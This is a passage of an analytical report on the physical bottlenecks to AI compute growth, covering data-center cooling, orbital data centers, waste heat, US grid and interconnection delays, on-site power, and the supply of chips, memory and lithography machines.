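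Liquid cooling also saves electricity. Forethought estimates that coolant can leave the chips at perhaps 40 to 60°C, which is hotter than the outdoor air almost anywhere, so fans can release the heat outside without refrigeration. Google and Meta, whose data centers are among the most efficient, use 7 to 10 percent of their electricity for cooling. Epoch AI uses a multiplier of 1.4, which implies a share of 29 percent, but that figure describes peak demand and includes electrical losses as well as cooling. Peak demand matters because a site has to reserve enough power for its hottest hour. If a site cut the share it reserves for cooling and electrical losses from 29 to 10 percent, it could run about a quarter more chips on the same grid connection.

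Many data centers cool their equipment by evaporating water, which saves electricity. Each kilogram that evaporates carries off about 2.4 million joules, so a site that removed one gigawatt of heat entirely this way would evaporate about 410 liters a second, or 36 million liters a day, roughly the household use of 120,000 Americans. Dry coolers, which only blow air over sealed pipes, evaporate nothing, but they need more fans and more land, and they work worst on hot days. Water is therefore a local limit. It is severe in dry regions, but a developer can usually avoid it by paying for dry cooling or building elsewhere.

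### Orbit

Several companies want to put data centers in space, where sunlight is nearly constant and no grid connection is necessary. Philip Johnston, head of the American start-up Starcloud, also cites the fresh water it would save, according to O'Callaghan (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space*. But a satellite has no air or water around it to take the heat, so it can only radiate heat away as infrared light. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the amount:

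power per area = emissivity × σ × T⁴

Here σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power, and emissivity measures how well a surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter. A panel at 330 kelvin (57°C) with an emissivity of 0.9 sheds

0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 330⁴ ≈ 605 watts per square meter

from each face, or about 1.2 kilowatts from both. One gigawatt therefore needs about 0.8 square kilometers of panel.

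Temperature has a large effect because the heat a radiator emits rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. At 30°C, the same gigawatt would need about 1.2 square kilometers of radiator. Van Berkel gets a small radiator by assuming 97°C, a temperature at which Elon Musk said accelerators can run. Forethought says they start to slow down at a lower temperature.

Radiators also absorb heat from the Sun, the Earth and the rest of the spacecraft. If this heat amounts to 20 percent of what a panel emits, the panel must be 25 percent larger, and at 40 percent it must be 67 percent larger. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, estimates that each megawatt of computing needs 2,500 square meters of radiating surface. Because both sides of a panel radiate, a gigawatt would need 1.25 square kilometers of panel. The solar array would be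 larger, at 5.6 square kilometers.

The area is feasible, so the dispute is about mass. The radiators on the International Space Station, a 1990s design, shed 13 watts per kilogram, so shedding one gigawatt would take 77,000 tonnes of them. Forethought estimates that warmer carbon-fiber panels could shed about 175 watts per kilogram, which would reduce the mass to 5,700 tonnes. At today's launch price of about $1,500 per kilogram, launching the radiators alone would cost $115 billion with the station's design and $9 billion with Forethought's. Nobody has flown panels as light as Forethought's at the necessary size. Turyshev's range for radiators, which includes structure and puncture protection, works out to 5 to 25 tonnes per megawatt, so Forethought's 5.7 is near the optimistic end.

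BCG, a consultancy, counts cooling among the main bottlenecks for orbital data centers, whereas Forethought expects it to make up only about 2 to 4.5 percent of their total cost. Both could be right, because BCG is rating how ready the technology is and Forethought is pricing a radiator that manufacturers have yet to build. In thermal simulations in *Space-CIM* (2026), a processor and its separate memory stacks also formed hot spots when radiator capacity was limited, which forced the processor to slow down. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) describes another design, which spreads small chips between a layer of solar cells and a radiator of the same area, so that heat travels only a short way and the satellite needs no pumps.

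Companies have so far flown only small tests:

- Starcloud-1, a 60-kilogram satellite with one H100, reached orbit in November 2025.
- China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run Qwen3, a language model by Alibaba.
- Google launched four of its own AI chips, called TPUs, on October 1, 2026. Xinhua's *Google launches satellite carrying AI chips to test performance in space* (2026) reports that the test covers radiation, temperature extremes and physical stress. By the end of the month a TPU had returned its first AI response from orbit, as Beals (2026), in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, announced.

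SpaceX's plans are far larger. In June 2026 it revealed AI1, a 150-kilowatt satellite described in Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026). If each square meter of radiator sheds 1.2 kilowatts, the satellite would need about 125 square meters. In November the US Federal Communications Commission licensed SpaceX to launch up to a million data center satellites under the name Starmind. On December 1 NVIDIA presented a version of its Vera Rubin system that the two companies had redesigned for space. The license is weak evidence that the satellites will fly soon, because it requires only one of them by November 2033, according to Canales (2026), in *Starmind*. Canales, a satellite analyst, used to work at Viasat, which had petitioned against the license.

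The cost of computing in orbit depends mostly on the launch price and the mass needed per kilowatt. Musk has spoken of 10 kilograms per kilowatt, while Turyshev calculates 34 to 59. At 40 kilograms, Turyshev finds that an orbital site could compete with one on the ground only if building and launching the spacecraft cost a total of $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. Launch alone on today's Falcon 9 rocket costs 3.4 to 13.5 times that. Forethought puts the break-even launch price at about $100 per kilogram, which would require SpaceX to fly each of its new Starship rockets about ten times. At that price, it estimates that a one-gigawatt site would cost $35 billion over five years in orbit, compared with $37.6 billion on the grid. At $250 per kilogram, the orbital site would cost $48.2 billion.

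Forethought's comparison includes a penalty for the lack of repairs in orbit. Technicians replace failed chips on the ground, but failed chips in orbit are not replaced, and their share of the solar panels and radiators goes unused. At a failure rate of 9 percent a year, a satellite would lose 38 percent of its computing power in five years.

Training large models in orbit is harder than serving users from there because training chips must exchange data constantly. Van Berkel compared 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites, each linked by laser to its nearest neighbors. If half the machines send data to the other half, the ground network has at least 4,000 parallel paths, while the satellites have 400 in a cubic formation or 89 in a flat one. Van Berkel concludes that inference in orbit may be feasible but that training frontier models there is unlikely to compete.

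Even if the price were good, data centers in orbit could add little computing this decade. US regulators have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year, which Forethought equates to roughly half a gigawatt of computing. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 already need about 30 gigawatts of power. SpaceX's stated goal of 100 gigawatts a year would take thousands of launches annually.

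### The planet

All the heat from computing on Earth eventually has to radiate into space. The Earth's surface is about 510 trillion square meters, so one watt per square meter over the whole planet is 510 terawatts, about 25 times the energy humanity now uses for all purposes. Starting from 100 gigawatts, AI's power use would have to grow by a factor of 5,100 to reach that level, which is a little over twelve doublings.

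Doubling the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere traps about 3.9 watts per square meter. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate is that this eventually warms the planet by about 3°C. At the same ratio, one watt per square meter of waste heat would eventually warm it by about 0.8°C. The delay would be mostly due to the oceans, which warm slowly. Land near the data centers would warm more.

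*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) argues that the Earth's capacity to shed heat will be the main bottleneck for AI in the coming decades if computation keeps growing exponentially. The timing depends heavily on the growth rate. If AI's total power use grew 1.8-fold a year, the current pace for newly sold chips, twelve doublings would take about 14 years. If it doubled every two years, they would take 24. Either path requires an energy industry many times larger than today's, so how fast power plants can be built would matter long before the planet's heat balance did.

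Fossil and nuclear plants heat the Earth by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed in their fuel, whereas solar panels and wind turbines mostly redirect energy that the Sun already delivers. The carbon dioxide from gas-fired data centers would cause far more warming than their heat.

Moving computers to orbit would remove their heat from the Earth, though Zhu and Zhu point out that the launches also produce heat. The launch heat is fairly small. A Starship burns about 1,000 tonnes of methane, which releases about 5 × 10¹³ joules. If it carries 150 tonnes at 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the cargo supports 3.75 megawatts of computing, which would take about five months to give off as much heat in orbit as the launch did.

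### Delay or extra cost?

In this decade, the chip and the rack are the scales at which heat limits computing. Power density restricts what designers can put on a chip, but the performance of every accelerator they sell already reflects that restriction, so subtracting it from compute forecasts would count it twice.

Cooling a data center building is mainly an expense. Forethought estimates that it costs about $3 billion per gigawatt, and van Berkel estimates that it makes up $5 billion to $10 billion of a site's total cost of $35 billion to $60 billion. It can also be installed quickly. Elon Musk's xAI brought its Memphis data center into service, including the cooling, in 122 days.

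A new generation of hardware can cause delays when it changes the cooling. In November 2024, the news site The Information reported that overheating had led NVIDIA to ask suppliers for several changes to its first 72-accelerator Blackwell racks. Local opposition can stop a project altogether. Forethought cites a count of $98 billion in American projects that residents had blocked or delayed by mid-2025, though not necessarily over water. These problems can delay a project by months or force it to move. They are unlikely to slow the whole industry much, because the cooling equipment is well understood and developers can build where water and neighbors are less of an obstacle, provided they can get electricity there.

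## Can electricity supply keep up?

"Power shortage" can mean three things. A country may generate too little energy over the year. It may have enough energy but too little generating capacity in the few hours when demand peaks. Or it may take years to connect a new user or power plant to the grid. Slow connections are the biggest problem for American data centers, followed by peak capacity, which is also getting tight, and then total energy.

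### Energy and peak capacity

The US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects that data centers will use nearly 12 percent of American electricity by 2030, almost six times their share in 2018 (Osmonbekov 2026, *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*). That is a steady draw of roughly 60 gigawatts. Existing plants could generate much of it, because many stand idle or run below capacity most of the time. As the newsletter Hyperdimensional points out, utilities size the grid for rare extremes, such as the hottest summer day in Texas.

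Growth in peak demand is harder to meet. NERC, which monitors the reliability of the North American grid, projects that summer peak demand will rise by 224 gigawatts, or 24 percent, over ten years. Utility Dive reports that new data centers account for most of the increase. A year earlier, NERC had projected a rise of only 132 gigawatts, according to Power Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources*. The forecast could be too high because it relies partly on developers' plans, and Goldman Sachs notes that developers often apply in several regions at once.

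A gigawatt of solar panels contributes less to meeting peak demand than a gigawatt of gas turbines, so planners rate each plant by its *effective load carrying capability*, the amount of demand it can reliably support. Solar's rating falls as more of it is built, because the panels all produce at the same hours and the risk of shortages shifts to the evening. The rating of four-hour batteries also falls, because once a grid has enough of them to cover short shortages, the remaining risk comes from longer ones.

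In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts to investors, apply such ratings to 40,000 American generating units. They find that the country adds barely 15 gigawatts of reliable capacity a year, which all new users have to share, while NERC's forecast implies that peak demand will grow by about 22 gigawatts a year (in an area that includes Canada). They calculate that US spare capacity will fall below required reserves by 2027. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern US, is already short. Its latest capacity auction secured a 14.4 percent reserve, about 6.5 gigawatts below its 20 percent target.

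### Where the years go

A company that wants to connect a power plant files a request with the grid operator and joins the interconnection queue. The operator studies how the plant would change the flow of power on surrounding lines and which lines would need upgrades. If the company accepts the cost, the two sign an interconnection agreement. The company then has to secure permits, financing and equipment and build the plant.

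American power plants that came online in 2025 took a median of five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025) gives a median of 22 months for plants built in 2008, 36 months for 2015 and 55 months for 2024. According to the American Public Power Association, well over three of the five years now pass before developers sign a grid connection agreement.

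Many requests to connect to the grid are speculative, and they slow down the serious ones. Only 13 percent of the capacity requested between 2000 and 2020 was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75 percent. Each withdrawal can force the grid operator to redo its studies for the projects behind it in the queue. Federal reforms that took effect in most regions in 2024 seem to be helping. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) puts the median wait at 4.8 years for plants finished in the first half of 2026, down from its figure of 5.5 years for 2025.

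A signed agreement doesn't guarantee that a plant will be built. In PJM's region, projects totaling about 24 gigawatts have fallen through since 2020 after signing, mostly because of problems with permits, supply chains or financing.

A data center, as a large user of electricity, goes through a similar process. Its developer asks the local utility for a given amount of power, and the utility checks whether its lines, substations and power supply can support it. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a typical case in which a utility promises 500 megawatts for 2027, then moves the date to 2029 because transformers and high-voltage breakers aren't available sooner. The developer may already have posted large deposits, while the utility often pays no penalty for the delay.

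Speculative requests clog this queue too. By April 2026, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts of new load, nearly five times the state's record peak demand. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) classifies 311 gigawatts of that as phantom demand.

The table compares the time it takes to build a data center with the waits for power. The construction time comes from the consultancy Deloitte, and the other figures come from Osmonbekov and the two SemiAnalysis articles.

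| Item | Time |
|---|---|
| Data center | 1–2 years |
| Gas turbine, from order to delivery | 3–4 years (formerly about 18 months) |
| Transformer for a power plant | 3–4 years (formerly about 18 months) |
| Efficient (combined-cycle) gas plant, planning to operation | 4–6 years in some regions |
| Any new power plant, request to operation | about 5 years |
| Grid connection for a large user in the slowest cities | 7–10 years |

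Manufacturers can't shorten these waits quickly, because expanding production takes two or three years. Hitachi Energy announced a new transformer plant in Virginia in September 2025 and doesn't expect to open it until 2028. A single part can also delay a whole transformer. The German supplier Reinhausen quotes a wait of three to five years for one type of bushing, the insulated fitting that carries current through the casing. An OpenAI manager told The Information that the company had almost considered assembling its own transformers because they were so scarce.

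### How many projects are late?

In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 data centers, totaling 16 gigawatts, that developers planned to finish that year. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reported that the firm expected 30 to 50 percent of them to be late. Up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction, although Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build. Latitude Media reports that 26 percent of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late.

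Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis dispute the 2026 estimate. They find from satellite images that the two largest cloud companies alone have more capacity under construction than the 5 gigawatts Sightline found for the whole US. They say that most of the "delayed" capacity consists of announcements without financing, permits or equipment, which nobody should have expected in 2026. Over six months, their forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1 percent for sites that the largest technology companies build themselves and by less than 5 percent for sites that others build and lease out. SemiAnalysis sells this forecast and has an interest in its rivals being wrong, but the construction visible in the satellite images is hard to dispute.

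*Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that the energy data firm Currence also predicted in July that 30 to 50 percent would be late. Currence's figures of 16, 5 and 11 gigawatts match Sightline's, so they are probably not independent evidence. Goldman Sachs offers a better base rate, reporting that about 72 percent of data centers due within a year have historically opened on time.

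Projects further out are less certain. Goldman Sachs expects only 50 to 60 percent of planned capacity to come online, as Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*. Politics has added to the risk. In July 2026, New York's governor imposed the first statewide data center moratorium, lasting up to a year. Wilden (2026) reports in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* that after the November midterm elections, the energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 gigawatts of planned capacity faced new risk, mainly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Many of those plans would never have gone ahead anyway.

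### Generating power on site

A developer that can't wait for the grid can build its own power plant, which is called *behind-the-meter* generation. Large, efficient gas turbines have the longest waits, so developers use smaller turbines, reciprocating engines (similar to ship engines) and fuel cells. Developers aim to start most of these sites in 2027 or 2028, while grid connections requested for the same period are often delayed until closer to 2030.

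A gas plant costs very roughly $2 billion to $3 billion per gigawatt, up to a tenth of the $30 billion total for a one-gigawatt site. An isolated site also has to buy spare generators, because it can't rely on the hundreds of plants that back each other up on a grid. The developer Crusoe, for example, plans 19 turbines of about 35 megawatts each for a campus in Texas. If two broke down, the other 17 would still supply about 600 megawatts.

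AI companies have made this cheaper by accepting more downtime. The traditional uptime target for data centers was 99.999 percent, which allows about five minutes of outage a year. At many of Meta's new AI sites, the target is 99 percent, which allows up to 88 hours. These sites have no backup generators, which saves about $1 million per megawatt.

Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They usually cost more than turbines, but they come in small units that a developer can install quickly, and they pollute the air much less. Lower pollution can matter a lot for permits. Oracle originally planned two gas turbine plants for its campus in New Mexico. State officials found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and each had to stay below 250 to avoid stricter rules. In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells,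 which would emit about 37 tons.

That solved the pollution problem, but the site still had no gas. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate for first power from 2027 to 2029, although Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver in the first half of 2027. On-site generation avoids the wait for the grid but requires waiting for pipelines and air permits, and the length of that wait varies widely by location.

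Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site plants to power well over half of new American data centers from 2028. BloombergNEF, a research firm, expects most data centers to connect to the grid eventually, according to Latitude Media. These forecasts are largely compatible, because many developers plan to use on-site gas until they get a grid connection.

Solar panels with batteries need no pipeline. In *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable*, Vernon calculated in 2024 that a 100-megawatt data center in Yuma, Arizona, would need 526 megawatts of panels, along with batteries, and generators to supply 1 percent of its yearly electricity. The panels' capacity has to be about five times the load because the sun shines only part of the day and the panels must also charge the batteries for the night. In San Antonio, which is cloudier, the data center would need 851 megawatts of panels.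 Vernon estimated that the Yuma system would cost about $7,000 per kilowatt, after a tax credit that is now expiring, and take less than two years to build.

For one gigawatt, that comes to $7 billion, nearly a quarter of the cost of the whole site, though it saves most of the fuel a gas plant would burn. The panels would cover around 100 square kilometers, which is practical in a desert. That limits where developers can use this option but leaves plenty of room in the southwestern US.

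### Cutting demand at the peak

A data center can also connect sooner if it agrees to use less power when the grid is strained. Suppose a region can supply 100 gigawatts after setting aside its reserves. Demand also peaks at 100 gigawatts, but it exceeds 95 gigawatts for only 50 hours a year and averages 97 during those hours. A developer wants to add 5 gigawatts of data centers.

If the new sites insist on full power at all times, the region has to build 5 gigawatts of plants that it needs for 50 hours a year. If they agree to cut back, they can run at full power in the other 8,710 hours. During the 50 tight hours, total demand would average 102 gigawatts, so they have to give up an average of 2:

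energy given up = 2 GW × 50 hours = 100 GWh

yearly use at full power = 5 GW × 8,760 hours = 43,800 GWh

The sites lose 0.23 percent of their energy, or less if batteries or generators cover part of the gap, but in the worst hour they have to draw no power at all. The benefit shrinks as more flexible sites join, because each one adds hours over the limit and deepens the cuts. The calculation covers only generation, so a site may have to cut back much more often if its local power line is too small.

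For AI companies, the obstacle to using power flexibly is mainly contractual. A site that serves users can't easily stop on a hot afternoon, when electricity demand peaks, though it can shift some work elsewhere or postpone training. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think flexibility could easily free tens of gigawatts, but they doubt contracts and regulation will change fast enough for it to matter much in the near term.

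Texas has gone furthest. Under rules that took effect in July 2026, a 1,000-megawatt site with its own generators can connect if it promises never to draw more than 100 megawatts from the grid. A site without generators can connect at full size if it lets the grid operator, ERCOT, reduce its load whenever lines are congested, until new lines relieve the congestion. Texas has long treated power plants similarly. Under a system called *connect and manage*, they can join before distant grid upgrades are finished if they accept that ERCOT will sometimes reduce their output. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee says this connects plants about two years faster than elsewhere in the country.

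### Is power the main bottleneck?

The heads of the largest AI companies say that electricity is a bottleneck. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, quotes NVIDIA's Jensen Huang as saying that "every data center in the future will be power-limited", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as saying that the company would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also treats electricity as the tightest limit on American computing capacity. Gillett agrees that power is the primary bottleneck but attributes it to slow power connections rather than a shortage of energy.

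Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, because electricity is a small part of a data center's cost and its owner can afford to pay much more for power that comes sooner. For example, at $60 per megawatt-hour, one gigawatt of power costs about $530 million a year, while the site itself costs roughly $6 billion a year when spread over five years. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the total by about 8 percent.

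Delay costs far more than the extra $530 million a year. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues infer that Anthropic earns tens of billions of dollars a year per gigawatt. Even at $10 billion, opening six months sooner would bring in $5 billion, enough to cover the extra cost for about nine years. This overstates the gain because revenue isn't profit, but the difference is large.

The argument's weak point is that paying more can move one buyer up the queue without shortening it. If every AI company offers more for the same turbines, the price rises but the number of turbines stays the same until the factories expand. Until then, paying more increases the total supply of power equipment only if it brings in other suppliers or technologies, as it has so far. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that newer suppliers of engines and fuel cells got around the turbine shortage far more easily than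 many had feared, and Knuhtsen and colleagues say that Chinese manufacturers are quietly filling American orders for transformers.

The record for 2025 and 2026 mostly supports Epoch AI's view. OpenAI roughly tripled its compute in 2025, and the AI chips in use worldwide reached about 30 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. SemiAnalysis expects the US to add a record 21 gigawatts of data centers in 2026. Many sites opened late, but growth did not visibly slow.

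However, some evidence suggests that electricity supply is limiting investment in data centers. An energy analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) forecast that growth in capital spending by the largest data center developers would slow in 2026 for the first time since 2023, to 58 percent of the previous year's growth, partly because Google and Meta had chosen to rely on the grid. We also can't tell from the record how much more Zuckerberg would have built with unlimited power.

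Late projects also slow growth less than the headlines suggest. Suppose new capacity grows 1.8-fold a year, as the trend in chip sales implies, and a third of it always arrives a year late. Each year then brings two thirds of its own planned capacity and a third of the previous year's:

2/3 + (1/3 ÷ 1.8) ≈ 0.85

New capacity falls 15 percent short of plan every year, which puts the industry about three months behind schedule, but new capacity still grows 1.8-fold a year. Power constraints would slow that growth only if the delays kept getting longer or affected a rising share of projects.

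Electricity supply could fall behind demand in 2027 and 2028. SemiAnalysis estimates that the US will add less than 10 gigawatts of gas plants a year until 2028. Rob Gramlich, a grid consultant quoted by Osmonbekov, says data centers account for about half of the growth in electricity demand. If they get half of the 15 gigawatts of reliable capacity that the country adds each year, the grid can support 7 or 8 gigawatts of new data centers a year, about a third of the 21 gigawatts expected in 2026. Existing spare capacity has covered much of the difference, but it is nearly gone. Once it runs out, growth at the recent pace will require on-site generation and flexible demand to expand several-fold within about two years. Funding is available, and most of the equipment doesn't depend on the slowest factories. Pipelines, permits and local opposition are more likely to cause a real slowdown.

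### China and the United States

China builds power plants much faster than the US. In 2025 it added 434 gigawatts of wind and solar, while the US added 53 gigawatts of large-scale generation and storage of all kinds, according to TechTrenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*. In 2024 China connected 429 gigawatts in total, about ten times as much as the US, according to an analyst quoted by the Delaware Valley Journal.

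These figures are maximum outputs, so data centers could use less power than they suggest. If the new wind and solar plants average 18 percent of their maximum output, 434 gigawatts of capacity supply about 78 gigawatts on average. That is still more than twice what all the world's AI chips needed at the end of 2025. In 2024, China also added 54 gigawatts of coal and gas plants, which can run at any hour. American developers planned only 6.3 gigawatts of new gas plants for 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA).

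The gap between electricity supply and demand may be narrowing. *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends*, a report from the energy data company Enverus, estimates that 95 gigawatts of American projects under construction are likely to start operating in 2026, nearly double the previous year's additions. Much of that is solar and storage, which count for less toward meeting peak demand.

China's lead in electricity has not given it a lead in AI computing, because its developers are short of advanced chips. Plentiful power does let them make do with less efficient ones. A chip that needs twice the energy for the same work seriously limits how much computing a site with a fixed grid connection can do, but this matters much less where another gigawatt is easy to get.

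## How fast can the supply of AI chips grow?

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Factory capacity grows much more slowly, and a new factory takes three to five years to build. Chipmakers have increased AI chip output faster than total capacity partly by moving existing capacity from phones and PCs to AI. At the current pace, they will have little left to move by about 2028 for memory and 2030 for processors.

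### Lithography machines

A chip factory prints circuits onto silicon with light. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML has capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 (ASML, 2026). It shipped 48 in 2025, according to *ASML Plans 60 Plus EUV Systems in 2026 as Memory Expansion Accelerates* (2026). ASML plans to add 30 percent for 2027 and is looking into another 30 percent for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 85 and then 110 machines.

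Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that ASML expects its planned supply to fall short of demand in both years, and that some customers already want to order for 2029 and 2030. ASML began building a second large campus in September 2026.

EUV machines last for many years, so each year's deliveries add to the fleet. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, notes on an interview with SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel, projects a fleet of about 700 machines by 2030, as ASML's output rises from 70 to 100 a year. Subtracting five years of those deliveries leaves roughly 275 machines at the end of 2025. Under ASML's newer plans, the fleet would then grow by about 25 percent a year, to 340, 425 and 535 machines at the end of 2026, 2027 and 2028.

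According to the same notes, 3.5 EUV machines are enough to make one gigawatt of AI chips, presumably in a year. At that rate, the 2025 fleet could have made about 80 gigawatts of AI chips a year if it had made nothing else. All the AI chips sold by then need only about 30 gigawatts, so EUV machines have not yet been the main limit. These figures are second-hand and rough. Patel expects the machines to become the limit between 2028 and 2030.

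### Wafers

Factories print many copies of a chip on a silicon disc called a wafer and then cut it up. Today's AI accelerators use the manufacturing generations called 5-nanometer and 3-nanometer. TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of these leading-edge wafers, and Samsung and Intel are its main rivals. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, based on TSMC's revenue and typical wafer prices, add up to 2.5 million wafers worldwide in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025.

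To build a new chip factory, a company has to secure land, permits, power and water, put up the building and its clean rooms, and install hundreds of machines. It then spends months raising the share of chips that work. The whole process takes three to five years, so almost any factory that will produce chips before late 2029 is already under way.

TSMC is raising its capital spending quickly. Mark LaPedus, in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, quotes an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen who expects the company to spend $56 billion to $60 billion in 2026, $80 billion in 2027 and $100 billion in 2028. But TSMC may not be able to buy as many EUV machines as it wants. The same analyst thinks it could get 38 in 2027, when it would like about 45.

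### Memory

The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in AI accelerators consists of stacks of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. Analysts usually measure HBM supply by sales revenue, which rose from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that memory's share of the component cost of leading AI chips rose from about half to two thirds over those two years. NVIDIA's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, more than twice as much as the earlier H200.

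Memory is the tightest constraint in the AI chip supply chain in late 2026. NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon took nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that manufacturers produced in the second half of 2025. By May 2026 all three HBM suppliers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI reported that the shortage would probably last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its EUV machines, which come from the same supply that TSMC needs. Memory production accounted for 51 percent of ASML's shipments in the first quarter of 2026.

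The shortage has spread to consumer products because manufacturers can use much of the same capacity for HBM and ordinary DRAM. The market research firm IDC estimates that AI orders and multiyear supply agreements take up about half of the available capacity for DRAM and for NAND, the memory used for storage (Faisal, 2026, *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More*). IDC expects no relief until late 2028.

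IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall by 14 percent in 2026 and another 12.6 percent in 2027, according to Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. That would bring shipments in 2027 to 953 million, the fewest since 2012. IDC expects PC shipments to fall by 13.9 percent and then 11.2 percent over the same two years. Its August forecast for smartphones in 2026 was slightly worse, a fall of 16.7 percent, according to Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026), in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*.

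### Packaging and assembly

TSMC also packages most AI chips, using a method called CoWoS that places processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Packaging limited supply more than any other step in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC responded by raising its capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, so packaging capacity can roughly double in a year.

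The shortage has since eased. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, from the newsletter TechSoda, cites the research firm TrendForce, which expects 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and a supply gap of about 10 percent, down from 20 percent early in the year. Epoch AI uses a lower range of 90,000 to 110,000.

Assembly is faster still. Turning a finished wafer into an accelerator ready for sale takes about ten weeks. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta then build the accelerators into servers and racks, and can usually add assembly lines within months. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year. Assembly and installation therefore delay each chip by a few months but do little to limit yearly output.

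### Why output has grown faster than the factories

The table shows how much faster AI computing power grew in 2025 than the equipment and materials used to produce it. The EUV machine figure relies on the fleet estimate above, and the HBM figure includes price changes.

| Quantity | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|
| EUV machines in use | about 1.2-fold |
| Leading-edge wafers | 1.5-fold |
| Packaging capacity | 1.9-fold |
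| HBM sales | 1.9-fold |
| Computing power of new AI chips | 2.7-fold |

Better chips explain much of the difference. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. At that rate, the industry needs only about 1.6 times as many chips each year to sell 2.5 times as much computing power.

Some of the gain comes from putting more silicon into each accelerator, which doesn't reduce the number of wafers needed for a given amount of computing. NVIDIA's Rubin is about nine times as fast as the 2022 H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, but it has two large processor dies instead of one. Speed per die therefore rose about 4.5-fold in four years, or 1.45-fold a year.

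Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity, measured in FLOP/s, grew 2.6-fold. Serving agents also depends on memory and on the links between chips, which FLOP/s doesn't measure.

Existing factories have also raised their output. Epoch AI's figures show production on TSMC's 5-nanometer process growing from 386,000 wafers in the first quarter of 2024 to 686,000 in the third quarter of 2025, years after TSMC introduced it. Part of this increase probably came from filling idle lines. Epoch AI assumes constant wafer prices, so a price increase would also look like extra production. TSMC is now converting some older 28-nanometer lines to 3-nanometer production, and ASML sells upgrades for machines already in factories. These measures work faster than building a factory, but a line that is already full can produce little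 more.

The remaining source of growth is capacity diverted from other products. In 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 percent of HBM and CoWoS packaging, but Epoch AI estimates they used only about 12 percent of leading-edge processor wafers. Phones, PCs and networking equipment took most of the rest, so AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding other customers.

The memory shortage makes it easier to shift leading-edge manufacturing capacity to AI chips, because it reduces the number of phones built and so the demand for phone processors. Wang (2026), in *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%*, reports a large drop in shipments of these processors. Many of them use older manufacturing processes, so the drop frees less leading-edge capacity than the 20% figure suggests.

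### How long can AI take capacity from phones and PCs?

If sales of AI computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year and each die becomes 1.45 times as fast, AI needs

2.5 ÷ 1.45 ≈ 1.7

times as many leading-edge wafers each year. Suppose total wafer output grows 25 percent a year, in line with the EUV fleet. AI's share of the wafers then grows by a factor of about 1.38 a year (1.72 ÷ 1.25), and doubles in a little over two years.

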